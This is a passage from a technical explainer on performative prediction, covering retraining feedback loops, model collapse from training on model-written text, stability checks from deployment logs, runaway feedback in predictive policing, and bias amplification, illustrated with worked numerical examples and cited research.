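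When several operators' effects add up, retraining can fail to settle even if each operator has correctly judged its own loop safe. Suppose two platforms promote the same video, and each second in either platform's forecast adds 0.6 seconds to watch time on both. Either platform alone would settle, but together they have a combined feedback of 1.2, and retraining does not settle at any positive step size. A platform that randomised only its own predictions would measure 0.6 and miss the problem. Self-defeating feedback again risks overshooting. Three travel apps with b = −0.5 each have a combined feedback of −1.5, so exact retraining diverges, while gradient steps settle if every app keeps η below 0.8. An app's safe step size therefore depends on its competitors' settings, which it cannot see.

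Narang and colleagues' theorem for gradient steps with exact gradients requires the joint ratio to be below 1/(2 + √2), or about 0.29. Their next theorem, for noisy gradients, requires only that the ratio be below 1, but uses a smaller step. It also covers exact gradients, which are noisy gradients with zero noise. The stricter limit comes from the step size and the method of proof.

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several learners who predict the same outcome. Under suitable conditions their models converge to a stable and optimal solution, but if the learners take steps that are too large, the dynamics can become unstable and then chaotic in the formal sense.

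Ordinary gradient steps on the scalar example cannot produce chaos, since their errors only shrink or grow. A multiplicative step can. Suppose several services start with the same forecast θ, the mean outcome is 3 − 2θ, and each service multiplies its forecast by exp(η(z − θ)), where z is the observed mean. This is a common way to keep a forecast positive. The next forecast is

θ exp(3η(1 − θ)),

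an equation that ecologists know as the Ricker model of fish populations. The stable forecast is 1, and the forecasts approach it for η below 0.67. Above that they alternate between two values, then four, then eight, and from about η = 0.9 they are chaotic at most step sizes. At η = 1, starting from 0.5, they run 2.24, 0.05, 0.92, 1.16, 0.72, 1.67, 0.22. Starting from 0.51 instead, the seventh update gives 0.59 where the first run had 0.22.

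The average of these forecasts nevertheless converges to 1. Each update multiplies the forecast θ by more than 1 when θ is below 1, and by less than 1 when θ is above 1. The forecasts stay within a fixed positive range, so the multipliers must cancel out over time, which requires 1 − θ to average zero. Under chaos, the order of the forecasts is sensitive to the starting point, but their average does not depend on order, so it can converge even though the individual forecasts never settle.

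The average forecast can settle without the forecasts forming a stable mixture. In this example the stability gap of the mixture is 2.5 times the variance of the forecasts, and with a constant step that variance never shrinks. A single service that always forecast 1 would have done better on the same outcomes. Chaotic runs with large constant steps therefore fall outside Farina and Perdomo's theorem, which requires low regret. If the steps shrink over time, η eventually drops below 0.67 and this kind of chaos stops.

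For several learners, Farina and Perdomo consider a mixture that picks a past round at random and redeploys every operator's model from that round. If each operator runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data, switching to a fixed model would lower its average loss on the mixture's data by at most its own Regret_T/T. This holds without limits on the feedback or the number of operators. Each operator's bound holds even if the others don't use no-regret algorithms, because the proof treats their models as part of the environment. For gradient steps on convex losses, the bound is the same as for a single learner.

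Operators can rarely deploy such a mixture, because they would all have to draw their models from the same past round. Suppose two operators forecast an outcome that matches their forecasts when they agree and is 5 when they differ. A history that alternates between both forecasting 0 and both forecasting 1 is stable. If each operator instead drew 0 or 1 independently, they would differ half the time, and both forecasts would then be far too low. Competing companies would have to share a random draw to reproduce the stable mixture, so for them the theorem mostly describes past deployments.

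### Language models trained on model output

A language model gives probabilities for the next word. If its training text contains the output of earlier models, the model influences its own data in the most direct way possible. Hardt analyses this loop for cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is lowest when the model reproduces the word frequencies in its training data. Let P* be the word distribution in real text and λ the share of training text that the latest model wrote. Then

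Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ,

so each round multiplies the distance between the model and real text by λ. With 90% synthetic text, 12% of the initial error remains after 20 rounds. This is Lee and Zrnic's mixture with b = 1. Alone, model-written text reproduces whatever the model already does, and any fixed share of real text is enough to bring the feedback below 1. Partial fitting slows the process. If each round moved the model only a fifth of the way to the frequencies in its data, the factor would be 0.98 and 67% of the error would remain after 20 rounds.

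The real share can shrink over time and still eventually remove the whole error, provided that the shares sum to infinity over all rounds. Shares of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on meet this condition, but shares of ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on permanently leave half the error.

Many pipelines keep old data and add to it. Hardt shows that the error then shrinks much more slowly, because each new batch of real text is a smaller share of the pool than the last. If the additions are the same size every round, the error after t rounds falls like t^(−r), where r is the fraction of each round's additions that is real text. The figures in the table are for an initial pool as large as one round's additions.

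| Real share of new text | Error left after 20 rounds, latest batch only | Error left after 20 rounds, whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 24% |
| 10% | 12% | 77% |
| 1% | 82% | 97% |

With 10% real text, the pool would need about two billion rounds to get the error down to 12%.

These figures seem to contradict experiments in which discarding old data causes models to degrade. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a language model on text written by the previous generation. After nine generations, the model responded to a prompt about church-tower architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes their distinction between early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, and late collapse, in which its output no longer resembles the original data in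 diversity or structure.

Hardt's recursion cannot produce this, because it assumes unlimited data and perfect fitting, which make each generation an exact copy of the last. With no real text, λ equals 1 and the model does not change. In practice, each generation learns from a finite sample. If a phrase has a probability of one in a thousand, a sample of a thousand phrases misses it 37% of the time, and a model that only copies frequencies can then never produce it again.

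Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared accumulating data across generations with replacing them each time. Under accumulation, each model trains on the original real data and everything earlier models generated, without distinguishing between them. They conclude that accumulation avoids collapse rather than just delaying it. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) had concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reply that in those experiments, too, the poor behaviour levelled off when data accumulated.

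A model with one parameter shows why accumulating data helps. Suppose each generation estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from n examples, then generates n new ones. If each generation trains only on the latest batch, every batch adds a sampling error of variance 1/n, so after 100 generations the variance is 100/n. If each generation instead trains on all the data so far, the batch for generation k is only 1/k of the pool, and its error adds 1/(k²n). The total variance never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times 1/n, although the share of real data in the pool falls towards zero. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) takes its title from this constant.

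Accumulating data therefore keeps a model close to its starting point, whether that was good or bad. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' design, the first pool is entirely real, so a perfectly fitted model would have no initial error for Hardt's slow decay to reduce. The only errors come from sampling, and a large pool dilutes them. If the first pool is biased, the same dilution makes the bias last a very long time. Operators should keep the original data if they trust them, and otherwise give more weight to recent real data.

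Later work has narrowed the claim that accumulating data prevents collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it does so under maximum-likelihood training (for language models, the same as minimising cross-entropy) if the class of models is sufficiently well behaved. It also constructs models that collapse severely even though the data accumulate. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that the debate depends heavily on what happens to old data. The error grows without limit when new data replace the old, but not when the data accumulate.

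*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data vanishes. *Context Collapse* reports that a share of 0.1% can be enough to cause it. Here collapse means that the error on real data stops improving as the dataset grows, not that it grows with each generation. The synthetic data also come from a distribution that differs from the real one, whereas in Hardt's loop they come from a model that is getting closer to real text. In the one-number model, suppose 0.1% of examples come from a source whose mean is off by one standard deviation. This shifts the estimate by 0.001 standard deviations however many examples there are, and that is also the sampling error of a million examples. Beyond about a million, more data from the same mixture hardly help. Both results can therefore be right about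 the same pipeline, since its error can stay bounded over generations without falling to zero as the dataset grows.

Hardt's recursion also assumes that the synthetic text consists of faithful samples from the model. Services often favour likely words instead, for example by lowering the temperature. A temperature of one half squares every probability and then rescales the results to sum to one. If a word follows a certain phrase 60% of the time in real text, this raises its share to 69% in the generated text, and a model trained on 90% generated and 10% real text moves to 68%. The next rounds give 80%, 91% and 95%, and the loop settles at about 96%. With half the text real, it settles at about 75%. Both loops settle quickly, after which retraining on the resulting mix no longer changes the model, but neither model reproduces real text.

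## Checking whether retraining has settled, and whether it settled well

An operator can use data the pipeline already collects to check whether a retraining loop has settled. Checking whether it settled on a good model is harder, because the data show only how people responded to models the operator deployed.

### The stability gap from logs

For each deployment, the operator needs the model's parameters and the data collected while that model ran. The calculation has three steps.

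1. Compute each deployed model's average loss on its own batch, before any update uses that batch. Average the results over all deployments.
2. Pool the batches, give each deployment the same total weight, and fit the single model with the lowest loss on the pool.
3. Subtract the fitted model's average loss from the average in step 1. The difference estimates the stability gap of the mixture of deployed models.

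The table shows these steps applied to the rainy commute. Exact retraining starts from a forecast of 30 minutes, and each deployment covers 10,000 trips. Trip times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, which adds 50 to every loss. The best single forecast for all four batches is their mean, 37.19 minutes.

| Deployment | Forecast | Mean trip | Loss of the deployed forecast | Loss of 37.19 | Difference |
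|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 100.00 | 53.96 | 46.04 |
| 2 | 40 | 35 | 62.50 | 52.39 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 35 | 37.5 | 53.13 | 50.05 | 3.08 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 36.25 | 50.78 | 50.44 | 0.34 |
| Average | | | 66.60 | 51.71 | 14.89 |

The gap is 14.89 over these four deployments and 0.06 over the next four. A gap computed over the whole history falls slowly because it includes the early mistakes, so the operator should also compute it over a recent window.

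The operator should estimate the sampling error from the difference in loss on each trip, since most of the noise cancels. This gives a standard error of about 0.013 for the gap in the second window. The average loss alone has a standard error of about 0.35, so a comparison based on two different sets of trips would miss a gap of 0.06.

Models with many parameters need another precaution, because the replacement in step 2 fits the noise in the pool as well as the signal. This makes the estimated gap too large on average. For linear regression with d parameters, N pooled examples and noise variance σ², the excess is about dσ²/(2N). With the 40,000 trips above, that is 0.001 for one parameter and 1.25 for a thousand. The remedy is to keep a random part of each batch out of all training, fit the replacement on the rest and compare losses on the part held back. This second estimate is too small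 on average, because the fitted replacement is not quite the best one, so the true gap lies on average between the two estimates.

An operator who ships only the latest model needs to measure that model's own gap. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe doing this by collecting data under the current model, refitting on those data and seeing whether the refitted model does better. In the table, the four forecasts have gaps of 50, 12.5, 3.1 and 0.8. The average of the individual gaps is at least as large as the mixture's gap and can be far larger. In the earlier cutoff example, pooled retraining reached a mixture gap of 0.0004 while each forecast's own gap stayed near ¼.

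For yes-or-no outcomes, a calibration test gives similar information. Suppose the model forecasts p, the outcome is y and the loss is ½(y − p)². The forecast's average excess loss over a replacement h(x) is then at most the average of (h(x) − p)(y − p). The replacement can therefore have lower average loss only if its differences from the forecast help predict the forecast's errors. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses this to show that if the averages of (p − ½)(y − p) and (h(x) − ½)(y − p) are within 0.01 of zero for every replacement h, the average excess loss is at most 0.02.

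### Signs of trouble

| Sign | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Successive updates point in opposite directions | Steps too long for self-defeating feedback, or a cutoff that many people cross together | Halve the step size |
| Updates keep pointing the same way | Outside drift, self-fulfilling feedback, or steps that are too short | Keep one model deployed for several rounds |
| Parameters stay at a limit | Self-fulfilling feedback, or a permitted range that is too narrow | Recompute the gap with replacements from outside the range |
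| The gap stops shrinking | Noise from constant steps, clipped gradients, refitting on the latest data only, or a nonconvex loss | Enlarge the batch, then average the unclipped gradients |

Alternation is harmless if the swings shrink. The forecasts in the commute table change by 10, −5 and 2.5 minutes, so each change is −0.5 times the last. In the scalar example, a ratio between −1 and 1 means the loop is settling. At −1 or below, it overshoots by at least as much each time, and above 1, the changes keep growing in the same direction. Halving the step size helps to distinguish two causes of alternation. If the steps were somewhat too long, the swings now die out, but if a cutoff is the cause, they get smaller and continue.

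A ratio close to 1 can come from outside drift or from feedback. Keeping one model deployed helps distinguish them. If people respond only to the current model, the data stop changing as soon as the model does. If the data keep changing, something other than the current model is affecting them, such as the season or earlier models. If the data stop changing, the operator can estimate b from two deployed models. A value well below 1 suggests that the steps are too short, and a value of 1 or more means that no step size will make the loop settle inside the range.

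If noise is why the gap stopped shrinking, a batch four times as large should cut the latest model's gap to about a quarter. If the average unclipped gradient stays away from zero, clipping is the likely cause, unless the model is at a limit.

### A loop that settles on the worst model

A loop can pass the gap test and still end at the worst permitted model. In the scalar example with a = 0 and b = 2, the mean outcome is twice the forecast. Suppose the forecast can range from −1 to 1, and the operator starts at 0.1 and takes one gradient step per deployment with η = 0.1. Each step multiplies the forecast by 1 − 0.1(1 − 2) = 1.1, so it reaches the limit of 1 after 25 updates.

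At that point outcomes average 2, and the best permitted forecast for them is 1, so the gap is zero and the loop has settled. But apart from noise, the performative risk is ½(2θ − θ)² = ½θ², which is highest at the two limits and zero at the forecast 0. That forecast is also stable, but retraining moves away from it after the slightest disturbance. A loop that starts at 0.001 reaches the limit after 73 updates.

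The mixture gap doesn't reveal the problem during the climb either, much as in the earlier example of capped watch-time forecasts. It is about −0.02 over the first 25 deployments, so the deployed forecasts did better than any fixed forecast would have done on the same outcomes. The individual gaps reveal the problem only for a while, rising from 0.005 to about 0.17 when the forecast is near two thirds, then falling back to zero as it reaches the limit. After that, the only sign left in the logs is that the best forecast without the limit would be 2, which would lower the loss by ½.

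### Stable and optimal models

An *optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all permitted models. In the scalar example without limits, the stable forecast is also optimal, because its average error is zero and the noise does not depend on the forecast. Stable and optimal models differ when a model can make outcomes easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example with two groups. In one numerical version, the model forecasts an event with probability ½ + θ for the first group and ½ − θ for the second, and the event happens with probability 0.6 + 0.3θ and 0.4 − 0.3θ. The stable forecasts are 64% and 36%, which match how often the event then happens. The optimal forecasts are 75% and 25%, although the event then happens 67.5% and 32.5% of the time. These exaggerated forecasts have an average squared error of 0.225, against 0.230 for the accurate ones, because they make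 both groups' outcomes more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that strong convexity limits how far apart the two kinds of model can be. Let D be the distance between a stable model and an optimal one, and let L_z be the most that the loss changes per unit change in the data. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least γD²/2. Deploying the optimal model shifts the data by at most εD, which can lower its loss by at most L_zεD. The optimal model comes out ahead only if this gain covers the disadvantage, so

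D ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

For a probability forecast with loss ½(y − θ)² and ε = 0.02, the distance is at most 0.04. For a travel-time forecast with errors of up to 30 minutes and ε = 0.5, the bound is also 30 minutes, so it is of no use to the operator.

Retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk even when feedback counts as weak. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows this with a loss whose simplest form is −zθ + ½θ², where the outcome z equals εθ and the feedback ratio is ε. At ε = 0.8, each round of exact retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so the model settles at 0. But the performative risk is (½ − 0.8)θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at 0. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the stable model's risk is 30 higher than the risk at either end.

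The loss in this example equals the squared error ½(z − θ)² minus ½z², so the operator benefits from large outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. Retraining improves only the forecasts, because ½z² does not contain θ. The same is true for any operator whose loss includes the outcome itself, such as a platform that wants long watch times. Miller and colleagues show that the stable model is the worst one here whenever the feedback ratio is above ½, although retraining converges for every ratio up to 1.

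Their paper also contains an example in which every model is stable. In a version without features, the outcome's mean and standard deviation both equal the forecast θ, which cannot be negative. Every forecast is right on average, so every gap is zero, and an operator would find the loop settled wherever it started. The risk, however, grows with θ².

Perdomo's later example shows that good calibration doesn't guarantee low error. In it, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 after a forecast p of at most ½, and p − 0.01 after a higher one. A forecaster who chooses at random between ½ and a number just above ½ passes every calibration test that varies continuously with the forecast, but has a squared error of about ¼, the highest possible in this example. Forecasting 0 or 1 would give an error of 0.01.

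Low performative risk is not always desirable either. In Perdomo's example, forecasts of 0 and 1 count as equally good because each makes the outcome almost certain. If the event were graduating from school, one forecast would make 99% of students graduate and the other would make 99% fail, so the loss has to reflect which outcome people want.

### Methods that aim at the lowest risk

The slope of the performative risk is the average gradient that retraining uses plus a term for how the loss changes because the data move. In the scalar example, the full slope is (1 − b) times the retraining gradient. At b = 2 this factor is −1, so retraining moves in the wrong direction. An operator who has estimated b can correct this by multiplying each step by 1 − b. In the runaway example, the forecast then shrinks by 10% per deployment and settles at 0.

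Miller and colleagues generalise this into a two-stage method. The operator deploys a series of randomly chosen models, regresses the resulting data on the models' parameters, and then collects baseline data under a model whose parameters are all zero. The operator can then simulate offline the data that any model would produce and choose the model with the lowest risk. Their guarantee holds if the data shift linearly with the model's parameters, the noise stays the same, and the loss is smooth and strongly convex. The number of examples needed then grows like d/Δ, where Δ is the allowed excess risk.

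Derivative-free methods deploy slightly altered models and follow the changes in measured risk, without modeling the response. The number of examples needed grows like d²/Δ². With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, this is a million instead of a thousand, ignoring constants. These methods also need the performative risk to be convex, which a convex loss does not ensure. Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex when ε is at most γ/(2β) and blending two models never produces data with higher loss than mixing the data from each. For squared error on outcomes that shift linearly with the model's parameters, the risk is convex at any strength of feedback.

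In a simulation of credit scoring, the two-stage method was more accurate than greedy and lazy retraining even at ε = 0.0001. It needed a few thousand examples, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. At ε = 100 the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy. The simulation favoured the two-stage method, however, because applicants shifted their features along a straight line, exactly as the method assumes.

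Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, reviews two alternatives. One estimates the missing part of the gradient but assumes the risk is convex, which is hard to verify. The other, by Jagadeesan and colleagues, doesn't require convexity and uses the data from each deployment to rule out other models, but must explore the whole parameter space. Zhao's own theorem replaces strong convexity with a weaker condition near the optimum. It also assumes the optimal model is stable, which removes much of the difficulty.

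All these methods expose people to models that the operator expects to be bad. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that optimality is hard to certify even after using these methods. Data from the deployed model are enough to check stability, but optimality depends on how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. An operator can partly check optimality by deploying one serious alternative to a random group and comparing each model's loss on its own group's data. This works if people respond only to their own predictions, as students do, but not if they affect one another, as drivers sharing a road do.

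### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and those patrols add to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a precinct with one officer and two areas. An urn contains one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by area. Every day the precinct draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the precinct adds another ball of the same colour.

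When both areas have the same crime rate, the right split of patrols is half and half, but the share settles at a random value that depends on the initial records. When an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the right split is 48% to 52%, but the model eventually sends every patrol to the second area.

This result concerns the very long run. Each new incident shifts the split less as the records grow, so moving from an even split to 90% in the second area would take roughly ten billion times as many incidents as the urn held at the start. Runaway concentration is a more realistic danger when the rates differ more, the initial records are lopsided or the software discards old data.

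The researchers' simulation has all three features. They used Oakland's police records and estimates of drug use, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing per day. In 1,000 runs of 1,000 days, the urn converged to sending every patrol to the area with the most recorded incidents. The crime rates would have justified sending that area 56.7% of patrols in a comparison with the second-ranked area and 61.0% in a comparison with a randomly chosen one. In the second comparison, the urn started with 609 balls for the first area and 7 for the other, so the first area already had 99% of the patrols. That comparison mostly shows that the loop did not correct biased records.

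Crimes that residents report reduce the problem, because residents report them no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the researchers' formula gives shares of about 60% and 66% for the two comparisons.

They also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, with 300 one-year runs and a 180-day training window. Its predictions fluctuated widely between runs and did not approach the right rates. A simple filter helped in both simulations: the precinct discards each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to that area. An area that gets 90% of patrols loses 90% of its discovered incidents, which cancels the effect of the extra visits. With this filter, the urn converged to the right rates, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them.

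The urn loop settled on a bad answer, much as the forecast did in the runaway example. When every patrol goes to one area, every discovery comes from there, so a forecast of where officers will next discover a crime is always right. Without forgetting, the urn is a form of pooled retraining under squared error, since the share of balls is the average of past outcomes. The later theorem of Farina and Perdomo therefore applies to it, and the stability gap of its mixture shrinks towards zero while the patrols concentrate. The PredPol loop failed differently, fluctuating widely and never settling near any one answer.

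Both simulations assume that officers discover crime at its true rate and that patrols do not deter it. Deterrence would be self-defeating feedback and work against concentration. The filter also depends on the first assumption, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail where the errors in crime records vary by area.

### Bias amplification

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies models that label their own future training data. In each round, people label m new examples and the latest model labels k more. The operator adds all of them to the old data and retrains on the whole pool. The paper tracks a bias statistic, such as how often the model labels a woman in a photograph as a nurse, and compares it with the same statistic in the human labels.

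Suppose two thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors, but the photographs don't show which is which. A classifier that gives the most likely label calls all of them nurses. If people and the model label equal numbers of new photographs, the share labelled as nurses in the pool rises from 67% towards 83%. A model that draws its labels at random in the original proportions keeps the share at 67%. But the biased classifier is right 67% of the time and the random one 56%, so an operator who tracks only accuracy would prefer the biased one.

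Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on this effect. If training never produces a model whose bias differs from that of its training data by more than δ, the bias stays within

δ(m + k)/m

of the bias in the human labels, however long the loop runs. The formula comes from a balance in the pool. The model adds δ to the bias that it learned, and the human labels dilute it. With δ of 2 percentage points and one human label in five, the limit is 10 points. With no human labels there is no limit.

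They tested the idea in three settings:

- **Image classification.** On CIFAR images with a skewed mix of labels, the bias remained stable, as the theory predicted. Retraining on the growing pool improved accuracy but increased bias.
- **Labelling roles in photographs.** The initial calibration error was large, and feedback significantly amplified gender bias.
- **Language generation.** With prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, toxicity and repetition increased over the rounds. Models that sampled their words were much more stable than models that used beam search, which looks for the most probable text.

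Deliberately overfitting the language model made beam search considerably more stable. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with earlier findings that classifiers which fit their training data perfectly tend to reproduce its label proportions, even when they always give the most likely label.

The theorem implies that bias in these loops cannot grow forever as long as people keep supplying a fixed share of the labels. It can still settle at a higher level, as in the earlier example of low-temperature sampling. Hardt's later result that a fixed share of real text removes the whole error applies only to a model that reproduces its training mix exactly.

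The stability gap cannot detect this kind of bias, because the model fits the labels it helped to create. To detect it, the operator has to compare the model's predictions with new labels from people who have not seen its output, separately for each group the bias might affect.
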